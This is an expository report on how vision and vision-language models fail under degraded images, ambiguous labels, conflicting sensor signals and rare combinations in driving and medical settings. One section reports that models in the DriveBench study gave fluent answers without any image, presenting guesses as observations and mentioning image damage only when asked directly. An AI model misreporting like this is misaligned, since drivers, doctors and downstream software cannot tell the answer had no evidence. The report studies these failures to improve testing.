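They first ran 972 scenarios, combining five weather and sunlight variables, each set at three levels, with four views of the sign, one clear and three obstructed. They then ran 1,056 more with harsher weather, more obstructions and altered signs. Many scenarios passed. The table lists seven of the failures they describe in detail.

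| Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence passed 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Night, heavy rain, same ambulance | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Cloudy day, heavy rain, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night, cloud, moderate rain and fog, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Low sun, extreme rain, fog, tree hides part of the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
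| Clear day, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Low sun, dense fog, same altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In rain at night, the mean confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.5 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.5 metres and passed the threshold at 12.5 metres. That is almost exactly the 12.4 metres that the formula requires for braking on a dry road, which leaves no distance for reaction time.

The ambulance contributed more to this than the rain did. On a clear day, the ambulance alone delayed detection by at least 12 metres, and bad weather added only one or two more. The evidence on fog is stronger because it comes from many scenarios rather than selected cases. As the fog thickened, the confidence of YOLOv8, one of the five detectors, fell for all four views of the sign.

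The detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs and received only camera images, whereas a robotaxi may also have a laser scanner, radar and a map. The simulator also simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. The results therefore show how these detectors fail, but can't be used to determine the failure rate of any car on the road.

The team also made two drives in a real car, with a person standing in front of the sign. At 10 miles per hour, the mean confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 miles per hour, the mean confidence was zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres, and none of the detectors found the sign. One drive at each speed is not enough to show that speed caused the difference. But the drive at 25 miles per hour shows that models do not always disagree when an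 input is too difficult for them.

### How often a detector misses a vehicle

Xu and Sankar (2026) measured how the chance that a camera misses a vehicle in plain view changes with the state of the image. Their working draft, *Evidence of Absence*, is mainly about using microphones to warn drivers of vehicles hidden around a corner, but the method requires knowing how often the camera misses visible ones.

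Xu and Sankar used video from five blind junctions, in a test set of 83 recordings, 42 of which contain an approaching vehicle. One detector marked the moving vehicles in the original frames. Xu and Sankar then added blur, darkness or noise, at four levels each, and ran a different detector on the degraded frames. In clean images, this second detector missed 4 per cent of the marked vehicles when they were straight ahead and 14 per cent when they were 20 to 30 degrees to the side. Under the strongest noise it missed 97 per cent. The miss rate rose with each level of blur, darkness and noise, so noise, rather than viewing angle, accounts for the 97 per cent.

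The clean figures are probably too low, since a vehicle that both detectors missed was not counted. The draft does not state how many frames each rate is based on. The strongest noise is also a laboratory extreme, so the 97 per cent measured at that level is not an estimate for an ordinary night.

The curve shows how strongly an empty detector result indicates a clear road. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a vehicle is approaching, and the detector never reports one that isn't there. If it misses 4 per cent of vehicles, an empty result lowers the chance to about 0.4 per cent. If it misses 97 per cent, the chance is still about 9.7 per cent. A car that treats both results as a clear road faces a risk more than 20 times as high in the second case.

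### Answers without the image

Removing the image is the most severe degradation, but models that also read text can still score above chance. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images from MMBench questions, the average score of nine models fell from about 88 to 41 per cent. MMMU-Pro has expert-level questions with ten options each, so random guessing would score 10 per cent. There the average fell from about 36 to 24 per cent, which means about two-thirds of the score did not depend on the image.

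Score drops in a corruption test need to be compared with how much the image contributed to the score. Mild glass blur removed about 45 per cent of the image's contribution on MMMU-Pro and 17 per cent on MMBench, although the score fell by less on MMMU-Pro (5.5 points, against 8.1 on MMBench). This is because the image contributed only 12 points on MMMU-Pro.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, ran the same kind of test for driving. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs and 17 conditions: clean images, 15 corruptions such as fog, a splashed lens or a crashed camera, and text alone. They tested 12 models and found that the models often gave plausible answers without any image and scored about as well as they did with clean images.

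Part of the explanation was that 78.6 per cent of the answers about the car's next movement were "going straight" in the dataset from which Xie and colleagues built DriveBench. A model that always gives this answer scores 78.6 per cent even with its camera switched off, and is wrong every time the car is turning, so they rebalanced the answers. They also criticise the usual ways of scoring written answers, which are to compare the wording with a reference answer or ask another language model for a grade, because fluent general remarks can score well under both.

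A model that scores highly without the image may still use the image when it has one. When the image is missing from a multiple-choice test, guessing from the question is the best available strategy, and a person would do it too. The fault is in presenting the guess as an observation. The models in DriveBench mentioned damage to the image only when asked about it directly.

A fluent answer of this kind is worse than a visible error because nothing prompts anyone to check it. If a camera fails and the screen goes black, the driver can take over. But if the system reports that the pedestrian on the left is walking away from the road, neither the driver nor the route-planning software can tell that the system produced the report without an image.

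In medicine, such an answer can also lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray with a note that the patient is a 65-year-old smoker who has lost weight. The file is corrupted, but the model still describes a suspicious mass because the patient's history makes cancer likely. The doctor already knew that history, but takes the description as independent evidence from the X-ray. Developers can test for this fault by removing the images from a medical test set, then checking how much of the model's score remains and whether it still describes findings.

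### Why confidence can stay high

Even an ideal observer can be confident about a black frame. When the image contains no information, P(y | x) equals P(y), the overall frequency of each answer. In the driving data above, the observer would give "going straight" a probability of 78.6 per cent. This is right on average, but it is the same for every car, so it cannot help identify the one that is turning.

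A neural network has a further problem. A classifier usually computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into confidences with the softmax formula:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The model's confidence depends only on the differences between the class scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 give the first class a confidence of 91 per cent. If blur weakens all the evidence and lowers every score by 3, the scores become 1, −2 and −2, and the confidence is still 91 per cent. The formula does not measure how much information the image contained. If training included only clear images, it never penalised the model for being confident about blurred ones.

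Corruption can also make a model's internal representations of different images more similar. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bao and colleagues that found this effect in CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and the effect grew as corruption became more severe. The model's confidence may then depend much more on which class lies near those representations than on what the camera recorded.

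Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models with 19 corruptions at five severities. They found that mild corruption could raise accuracy, because some wrong answers flipped to right ones, even as the models' distribution of confidence over the answer options became less reliable. They chose questions on which corruption changed the models' predictions, so the results show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

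A system that hands over to a person when its confidence drops will therefore fail to do so if its classifier stays confident as the image degrades. An object detector's confidence can fall instead, as it did in the stop-sign tests, but low confidence can mean either that there is no sign or that the image is too poor to tell. Lowering the threshold does not distinguish these cases and would cause more false alarms. The system needs a separate estimate of image quality, for instance from a runtime monitor.

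### Synthetic and real weather

These experiments can show that fog makes a model less accurate, but not how often fog will occur in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness with each corruption weighted by its real-world frequency, but their ImageNet-C score weights all 15 corruptions equally, so frost counts as much as brightness even for a car driven where frost is rare. The frequencies have to come from data collected in actual use, such as clinics' counts of ungradable images or the US investigation of Tesla crashes in low visibility.

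It is also uncertain whether artificial fog affects a model as real fog does. ImageNet-C draws its fog with a random-texture algorithm. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of artificial and real image degradation on models that assign every pixel of a street scene to a category. All the models had been trained on the same set of street images. The researchers tested them on images from that set, artificially damaged at the middle level of severity, and on real photographs of similar scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

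Averaged over all corruptions, the models' scores on artificial and real damage correlated at 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial changes in brightness and real night. Scores in artificial fog therefore account for only about 12 per cent of the variation between models in real fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better, with a correlation of 0.68.

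Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern and treats even the weak correlations for fog and brightness as support for artificial tests. That conclusion is too strong for anyone who has to verify a model in fog, because a high average does not make up for the weak correlation there.

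Even a perfect correlation between models' scores in artificial and real snow would not show that the losses are equal. If every model lost 5 points in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would be 1, but a developer who relied on the artificial test would underestimate the loss in real snow by 25 points. Artificial snow is therefore better for choosing between models than for deciding whether any of them is safe.

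Developers can make artificial weather more realistic by matching it to photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected measures of the image's appearance fall within the range found in photographs of real rain and snow. The paper states that this matching does not test whether the models that perform best in artificial weather also perform best in real weather.

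Real weather also changes more than the image. People put up umbrellas, wet roads reflect headlights, and cars need longer to stop. Weather can also degrade several sensors at once. Xu and Sankar degraded only the video when they tested their combined system of camera and microphones, which still registered at least 87 per cent of the hazards in view when the camera alone registered 3 per cent. They point out that heavy rain can both soil the lens and drown out the sound of an approaching car.

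## Experiments with ambiguous inputs and conflicting signals

Unlike a degraded image, an ambiguous input has no clean version whose label everybody accepts, so a tester first has to decide what a good output would be.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can be uncertain because it has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty) or because the input is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty). More training data can remove epistemic uncertainty.

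*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) illustrates the difference between rare and ambiguous inputs with a model that checks ultrasound images for cancer. If hardly any training images showed an implant, the model may mistake a patient's implant for a sign of cancer. A doctor can label that image correctly, and the developers can add it to the training data. But if an image of a familiar kind doesn't show enough to tell whether the patient has cancer, the doctor can't label it with certainty either. The most useful output is then a probability, which the patient can use to decide about further tests.

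### When expert readers disagree

Suppose ten expert readers look at a picture of a skin lesion, and six call it benign and four malignant. If a classifier says "benign" with probability q and "malignant" otherwise, its chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen reader is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, where it is 60 per cent. No classifier that gives a single label can do better on images with this split.

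If readers in general split 60 to 40 on an image, a model that always gives the majority label agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60 per cent of the time, while two readers agree with each other 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The model therefore scores 8 points higher than the average expert on these images, although it may be no better at telling which lesions are malignant.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, found nearly the same ceiling in real data. They compared three radiologists' labels for 500 chest X-rays with the majority label of five other radiologists. The three matched the majority about 95 per cent of the time when the five agreed, and 63 per cent of the time when the five split three to two. A reader with a 60 per cent chance of matching the majority on each image has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching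 it on at least 80 images out of 100.

Ambiguous images can also make a weak model look as good as a doctor. One task was to say whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a pacemaker or a tube. The radiologists' F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms, was 0.98 where the five readers agreed and 0.72 where they split. Three versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored about 0.76 in both groups, far behind the radiologists on the clear X-rays and slightly ahead on the unclear ones. An average over both groups would hide most of the gap. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement.

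The 60 per cent ceiling limits agreement with readers, not accuracy. A laboratory can establish whether a lesion was malignant by examining its tissue, however the readers voted. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, used a collection of magnified skin images in which many labels had been confirmed this way. They trained five types of neural network on these images and found 823 that all five got wrong. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, there would have been no more than about three.

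The networks might have shared these errors because they shared training data. To check, Cino and colleagues showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' accuracy was 66.2 per cent on the easy images and 29.6 per cent on the difficult ones. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop, since tissue examination had confirmed the diagnosis for 245 of the 254 difficult images whose labels the team could trace. Poor image quality explains part of the drop, but it gave the dermatologists trouble with only 18 of the 270 images.

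On the difficult images, the dermatologists also agreed with one another more than with the labels. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.275 among the dermatologists and 0.08 between their diagnoses and the labels. The two figures come from different versions of the statistic, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of these lesions look like the wrong disease rather than a borderline case. For example, the dermatologists' majority verdict was "mole" for 18 of 58 difficult melanomas. An ideal observer would give melanoma some probability in such a case, but if every reader said "mole", their answers would not show that melanoma was possible. Disagreement between readers is therefore a useful sign of ambiguity, but developers can't rely on it to find every ambiguous image.

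### Keeping the spread of labels

Most data sets store one label per image and omit any disagreement among annotators. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) instead kept the ranked lists of possible diagnoses that several dermatologists had given for photographs of skin conditions, choosing from 419 conditions.

They separate the uncertainty inherent in an image from the uncertainty that comes from having few readers. In the ten-reader example, the share of all experts who would call the lesion benign could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Asking more readers would narrow that range, but a thousand readers might still split 60 to 40.

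Stutz and colleagues therefore generated many sets of probabilities for the possible diagnoses, each compatible with the dermatologists' lists, and scored the models against all of them. For at least a quarter of the images, the most likely diagnosis was substantially uncertain. A single model's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which set was used. When models had to name the two or three most likely conditions, rather than just include the most likely one in their predictions, their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed.

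For one image, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma among their diagnoses, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Two models each suggested three conditions. Both included haemangioma, so both would be scored as correct if that were the single stored label, but only one included melanoma.

Training can use the spread of labels too. *The problem with the 'truth'*, an article on diagnosing endometriosis, proposes this because ultrasound, MRI, surgery and tissue examination often point to different conclusions. *The problem with the ‘truth’* recommends "soft" labels, which record the distribution of opinions instead of a forced yes or no. If the model reports a probability q that the lesion is benign, and training penalises the squared error, the expected penalty for the lesion with the 60–40 split is

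0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q²

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Training on the majority label would instead push the model towards reporting 100 per cent.

The quality of soft labels depends on the question the readers were asked. Stutz and colleagues point out that readers can disagree about an easy image because the instructions were unclear. A model trained on those labels would learn uncertainty caused by the instructions as well as uncertainty about the disease.

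Data sets that merge the readers' answers also make later tests harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared models with individual dermatologists, so it had to reconstruct which diagnoses belonged together. This worked for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. The test therefore used those 78, about which the dermatologists had been less confident than about the other 240.

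### Making ambiguous images

Ordinary test sets contain too few ambiguous images to test how well a system recognises them. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images that a network was least certain about, out of 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They judged only 18 of the 300 to be possibly ambiguous. Many of the others were clear digits that the network had not learned well.

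They therefore generated ambiguous images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. For each pair of digits, such as 3 and 8, they trained autoencoders that placed all the 3s in one region of a two-dimensional map and all the 8s in another, with a gap between them. Images rebuilt from points in the gap had features of both digits. A second network estimated the probability of each digit, and they kept only images for which the two probabilities were close. They did the same for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags.

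Networks that had seen such images in training picked the more likely digit about 53 per cent of the time, but the right digit was among their top two guesses 98 per cent of the time, as expected if the images were ambiguous between two digits. The clothing pictures are less realistic, because no real product is halfway between a shoe and a bag.

Weiss and colleagues then tested 16 methods for detecting inputs that a model is likely to get wrong. Most use the model's confidence, while others measure how far an input lies from the training data. The table shows the probability that each of five methods rates a random difficult image as more suspicious than a random normal one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

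| Method | Ambiguous digits | Corrupted digits | Ambiguous clothes | Corrupted clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the model's confidence over the classes (entropy) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Average confidence of 20 networks | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Distance from typical internal activity (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Distance from the nearest training examples (DSA) | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
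| Error in rebuilding the image with an autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

The methods that were best at detecting corrupted images were the worst at detecting ambiguous ones. MDSA even gave ambiguous images lower anomaly scores than normal ones. This happens because an ambiguous image can closely resemble the training data. A system that checks only for that resemblance will accept a typical image of a lesion that nobody can diagnose by eye.

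The experiment's design may make the contrast sharper than it would be in practice. Weiss and colleagues deliberately put ambiguous images into the training data so that they would not also be unfamiliar, as they often would be in a real collection. The contrast is also mainly one-sided, because averaging the confidence of 20 networks worked almost as well as the distance methods on corrupted digits. It did less well on corrupted clothes, and it takes about 20 times as much computing as running one network. Larger and more realistic images might change all of these scores.

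### Classes without a clear boundary

For some tasks, no amount of training can make a classifier robust, because no clear boundary separates the classes. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) proves this for inputs that a person can't tell apart. Suppose people can't distinguish two lengths that differ by less than 2 per cent. A chain of 82 steps, each too small to notice, then leads from 2 millimetres to 10. Any classifier that labels 2 millimetres "small" and 10 millimetres "large" must give different labels to two neighbouring lengths in the chain, even though they look the same to a person.

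In general, a classifier with m classes can avoid such pairs only if the inputs fall into at least m groups with no chain of look-alikes between them. If a single chain connects all inputs, every classifier with two or more classes has such pairs. The theorem does not establish which real tasks have inputs connected in this way. Researchers would have to check, for example, whether images of moles and melanomas form an unbroken chain. The theorem also concerns differences that people can perceive, and instruments can detect smaller ones, as a ruler does with lengths that look equal.

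Adding a third answer, "unclear", makes it much less harmful when a model gives different answers for near-identical lesions. This can still happen, because there is still a boundary between "benign" and "unclear". But if the "unclear" region is wide enough that lesions on opposite sides of it look noticeably different, the model can no longer call one of two look-alike lesions "benign" and the other "malignant". At worst, one patient is told that the lesion is benign while another with a near-identical lesion goes for a further test.

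### What a test can require

For an ambiguous state, the tester has to specify a set of acceptable outputs rather than one right answer. For the lesion with the 60–40 split, the tester could accept "benign or malignant" or a referral to a specialist, and reject "benign" alone. The tester should also require a single answer when the image is clear, because otherwise a model that refers every patient would pass.

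The next step can be clear even when the diagnosis is ambiguous. If missing a malignant lesion is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of malignancy is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A 40 per cent probability therefore easily justifies a biopsy, even though the diagnosis is uncertain. But grouping diagnoses by what a doctor should do next doesn't always remove the ambiguity. When Stutz and colleagues reduced their 419 conditions to low, medium and high risk, many cases remained uncertain.

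How a car should behave is often easier to specify than what its model should report. *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a former developer at Perceptive Automata, which made perception software for self-driving cars, argues that many of the most useful questions about a scene have no single correct answer. Two people may disagree about whether a woman at the kerb wants to cross. If a test allowed only one correct label, one of their answers would be marked wrong, though both people would probably accept that the car should slow down.

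In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present a safety checker for household robots. It compares each plan with formal safety rules, such as a ban on heating metal pots in a microwave, and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". If the checker can't establish a fact that the rules depend on, it asks the user. In tests, the robot planner took no hazardous actions and achieved 77.3 per cent of its goal conditions. However, abstaining protects against uncertainty only when the system detects it. The checker relies on a vision model to describe the scene, so it would approve microwaving a metal pot if that model confidently reported the pot as ceramic.

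### Why signals conflict

Two signals can each give a clear answer and still contradict each other. What the system should do depends on the reason.

Sources sometimes conflict because one of them is wrong. A car's radar may detect a stationary object ahead while the camera shows an empty road. The radar may have picked up an echo from a bridge overhead, or the camera may have missed a grey lorry against a grey sky. The system should look for further evidence and, until it has some, drive in a way that is safe in either case.

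In other cases both sources are right, but one has more authority. When a police officer waves cars through a red light, a car can recognise both the gesture and the light and still do the wrong thing. Developers have to build in the traffic law that the officer overrides the light, because a better sensor would not supply it. Manual traffic control has already been the subject of a recall.

Signals can also seem to conflict because the list of possible answers is too short. A normal electrocardiogram with raised troponin, a protein released when heart muscle is damaged, looks contradictory if the only options are "large heart attack" and "healthy heart", but some heart attacks produce both results.

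A scan and a patient's history often differ only in degree, and then neither has to win. Suppose a patient's symptoms and age suggest a 30 per cent chance of a disease, but the scan looks clear. If clear scans occur in 20 per cent of patients with the disease and 90 per cent of those without it, the chance of disease after the scan is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 8.7%

Using only the history would leave the estimate at 30 per cent, while treating the clear scan as final would reduce it to zero. The calculation assumes that the scan and the history are independent given whether the patient has the disease, which is not true if the radiologist read the history before interpreting the scan.

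### Four ways to combine sources

Developers can let a neural network learn how to combine its sources. In feature fusion, the network merges its internal representations of, say, the camera image and the laser scan, and produces one answer. This can work very well on ordinary scenes, because the network learns which details of each source are useful. But the sources agree in nearly all training examples, so the network gets little practice in choosing between them when they disagree. It may rely mostly on one source, and its single answer doesn't show that the sources conflicted.

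Another method is to weight each source by its reliability. For two independent measurements x₁ and x₂ of the same distance, with standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and its standard error is 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). Suppose a camera places an obstacle at 60 metres and a radar places it at 40 metres, each with a standard error of 2 metres. The formula gives 50 metres, plus or minus 1.4. If the camera saw a car and the radar detected a bridge, there is nothing at 50 metres. The standard error would also be 1.4 metres if both sensors had reported 50, since the formula doesn't take their disagreement into account. A careful system therefore checks whether two measurements could plausibly describe the same object before averaging them.

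Voting avoids meaningless averages but needs at least three sources to break a tie. If three sensors are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time. But some conditions, such as low sun, can make two cameras fail together. If two of the three sensors are cameras that always fail together, they outvote the third whenever they are wrong, and the error rate is back to 5 per cent.

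With a fixed priority, one source always overrides another. This suits conflicts between an officer and a traffic light, because the law already ranks them. It works badly for sensors, whose reliability depends on conditions. A car that always prioritises its camera over its radar will do so even in fog, when the camera is less reliable. The rule about officers can also fail if the car misidentifies an officer or follows a gesture meant for another lane.

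### Tests of pictures against text

Conflict tests are easy to run on vision-language models, because a tester can pair a picture with a sentence that contradicts it. *Words or Vision* (2025) measured how often models followed the text in such cases. Open models usually did so more than half the time, and Claude Haiku, a small proprietary model, had a text-preference rate of 87 per cent in one comparison. Claude Sonnet was the most resistant to misleading text of the models tested. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text less often overall, but it followed wrong text in 29 per cent of cases and correct text in only 13 per cent. *Words or Vision* calls the general pattern "blind faith in text". All of these models now have successors.

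*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) points out that a model's answers may often match the text only because the model is biased toward one of the two answers. Suppose the picture shows a cat, the text says "dog", and the model answers "dog". If the tester swaps them, so that the picture shows a dog and the text says "cat", a model that follows the text will answer "cat", but one biased toward "dog" will answer "dog" again. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) uses a different check, also asking models to report what the text says when the picture contradicts it.

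A model can also be right to follow the text, for example when it can barely make out a blurred picture but the document is clear. *The Illusion of Grounding* therefore compares models with an ideal observer, which weights each source by the strength of its evidence. A model can depart from this ideal by giving too much weight to the text ("knowledge inertia") or to the picture ("sensory capture").

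Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested this idea on four openly available models, using 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes. Each question came with a picture and a passage that supported different answers, such as a picture of a blue sky and a passage describing a grey one. The researchers blurred each picture at six levels and replaced words in each passage with random ones at six levels, which gave 36 versions of each question.

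The more the passage or the picture was degraded, the more the models favoured the answer from the other. With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the picture for documents but the text for street scenes. Mildly blurring the document images reversed its preference on that task, probably because small print became unreadable. A rate of following the text measured on one task therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

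Barua and colleagues explain the results with a formula that adds up the evidence:

s = β(T) · e(T) + β(V) · e(V) + π

Here s is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the text's answer over the picture's, and π is its preference before it sees either source. The terms e(T) and e(V) measure how far the text and the picture each shift that preference when the model sees only that source, and the two β values are the weights the model gives these shifts when it sees both. An unbiased observer that treats the sources as independent would give both shifts a weight of 1.

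They fitted the two weights on questions with at most one damaged source, then predicted the answers to new questions, including versions with both sources damaged. The formula accounted for 80 to 86 per cent of the variation in three models' preferences and 69 per cent in the fourth's. A rule in which the model follows the more convincing source accounted for only 45 to 61 per cent. The models therefore seem to blend the sources rather than pick one.

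A model that seems to have "blind faith in text" may therefore not be giving text more weight than pictures. In an example with invented numbers, the text shifts the log odds by +4 and the picture by −2. If the model gives the picture a weight of 1.2 and the text only 0.8, the total is 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8, a 69 per cent chance of following the text. The model is more likely to follow the text because the text is more explicit, despite its lower weight. Telling such a model to pay more attention to pictures might not help much, but improving what it can extract from them could.

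However, a model can behave like a Bayesian observer and still be unsafe. Barua and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence by the model's reaction to each source, so a model that gives far too much weight to any written sentence could fit the formula perfectly. They also deliberately treated neither answer as correct. To find out whether a model will overlook a tumour because the referral note reads "no abnormality", a hospital needs cases in which the truth is known.

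Blending also hides whether the sources conflict or are both uninformative. If the text shifts the log odds by +5 and the picture by −5, and the weights are equal, the model gives even odds. It would also give even odds if the text were gibberish and the picture black. Somebody should find out which source is wrong in the first case and supply a better picture in the second. A monitor can't distinguish these cases from the final probability alone, so it needs each source's separate answer.

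### Whether to remove a sensor

Companies developing self-driving cars disagree about whether using several types of sensor is worth the conflicting readings that can result. Tesla began dropping radar from its new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras, while Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that additional sensors make a car less safe because it is unclear which to trust when their readings conflict.

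The argument has some merit. Suppose a camera misses 1 per cent of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of clear scenes, while a radar misses 5 per cent and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, the possible designs compare as follows.

| Design | Obstacles missed | False alarms in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 1% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.05% | 1.1% |
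| Brake only if both do | 5.95% | 0.001% |

Adding the radar and braking when either sensor reports an obstacle makes false alarms 11 times as common, and unnecessary sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. Braking only when both sensors agree makes misses about six times as common. A camera-only design avoids this choice, costs less and lets developers concentrate on one sensor. Its supporters also point out that people drive mainly by sight.

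But an ideal observer never does worse with an extra source, because it can ignore that source. Removing a sensor therefore improves a system only if the system combines its sources badly. Supporters of removal can answer that real systems often do, since conflicts are rare in training data and learned fusion handles them unpredictably. That is a reason to improve how the system combines its sources, which removing the sensor avoids. There are also alternatives to the table's two simple rules. For example, a car can slow down gently when only one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard when both do.

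The argument for keeping the second sensor is that disagreement between the two reveals errors. If a car has only a camera and the camera misses a pedestrian, nothing indicates the mistake. If the car also has a lidar that detects something there, the conflict shows that at least one sensor is wrong, though not necessarily which one.

Disagreements also help developers measure errors that nobody has labelled. Suppose that, out of a large number of real obstacles, both sensors detected 9,500, only the camera detected 200 and only the lidar detected 300. The lidar has then exposed 300 failures of the camera. If the sensors' errors are independent, the number that both missed is about

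200 × 300 / 9,500 ≈ 6

The total number of obstacles can be estimated from the detections of two sensors, using the method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low if some obstacles are hard for both sensors to detect, as a small dark object in heavy rain may be. A second sensor of a different type is therefore more useful than another camera, but less so in weather that affects both sensors.

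Developers can compromise by fitting lidar only to their test cars, which lets them find many of the conditions in which the camera fails and retrain the model before release. But if mud gets on the camera lens of a customer's car, the car still has nothing to check the camera's image against.

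## Rare combinations and failures hidden inside test sets

A model can also fail on a sharp, unambiguous image. Its development data may include every object in the scene thousands of times, but never in that combination.

### Why combinations outnumber images

Ten factors, such as weather, lighting and a pedestrian's clothing, with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Even if a million images were spread evenly over them, about 90 per cent of the combinations would have no image.

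Some combinations of features are much rarer than others in real images. If three features each occur independently in one image in 100, all three occur together in one image in a million. A data set of a million images then has about 10,000 examples of each feature but, on average, only one of the combination. Collecting images from the web doesn't remove the problem. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) examined which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. Most possible pairs never occurred, and even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" were rare or missing.

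Small combinations are much easier to cover. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors, and each choice has 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs. There are likewise 120 × 125 = 15,000 triples. Every test scene contains 45 pairs, so a short, well-chosen list of scenes can include all of them. Such a list is called a covering array. Here is one for three factors with two values each.

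| Test | Lighting | Road | Pedestrian's clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Pale |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Dark |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dark |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Pale |

The four tests include all 12 pairs but only half of the eight full combinations. One of the missing combinations is a person in dark clothes on a wet road at night, where the imaginary pedestrian detector discussed earlier failed half the time.

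With ten factors of five values, a covering array needs at least 25 tests, because any two factors have 25 pairs of values and each test includes only one of them. But 25 tests are not enough. If they covered everything, each pair would occur exactly once, so two tests could never agree on more than one factor. Each value would occur in five tests, so any given test would share each of its ten values with four others. That would require 40 different tests besides the given one, but there are only 24. Six factors is the most that 25 tests can cover. For ten factors, known constructions use no more than 45 tests.

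An array of 45 tests contains at most 45 × 120 = 5,400 triples, so it leaves out at least 64 per cent of all possible triples. It also tests each pair only a few times. That is often enough for conventional software, where a bug triggered by two settings tends to appear whenever both are present. A learned model, however, may handle one image of a wet road at night and fail on the next. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at 1 per cent for every pair requires 300 tests of each pair without a failure, and therefore at least 25 × 300 = 7,500 tests in total.

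### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

A covering array also depends on which factors the tester lists. Koopman's two scenes, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding one, call for different actions. If the list records only whether a scene contains a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, the two scenes have identical entries. To distinguish them, the tester has to add a factor for whether the pole is fixed.

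The car has to determine whether the pole is fixed. Koopman lists several clues, such as high-visibility clothing or the base of the pole touching the road surface, but they can mislead, for instance when the construction zone is hidden around a corner. Position also matters in his school examples, where a stop paddle means stop when a crossing guard holds it out but nothing when it hangs at the guard's side.

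*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of new combination. In the first, the objects and their relations stay fixed while their features vary, as when a worker's vest is orange instead of yellow. In the second, the set of objects and relations changes. Covering arrays suit the first kind well. They are harder to use for the second because a tester can list five kinds of weather but not every arrangement of people, poles and signs.

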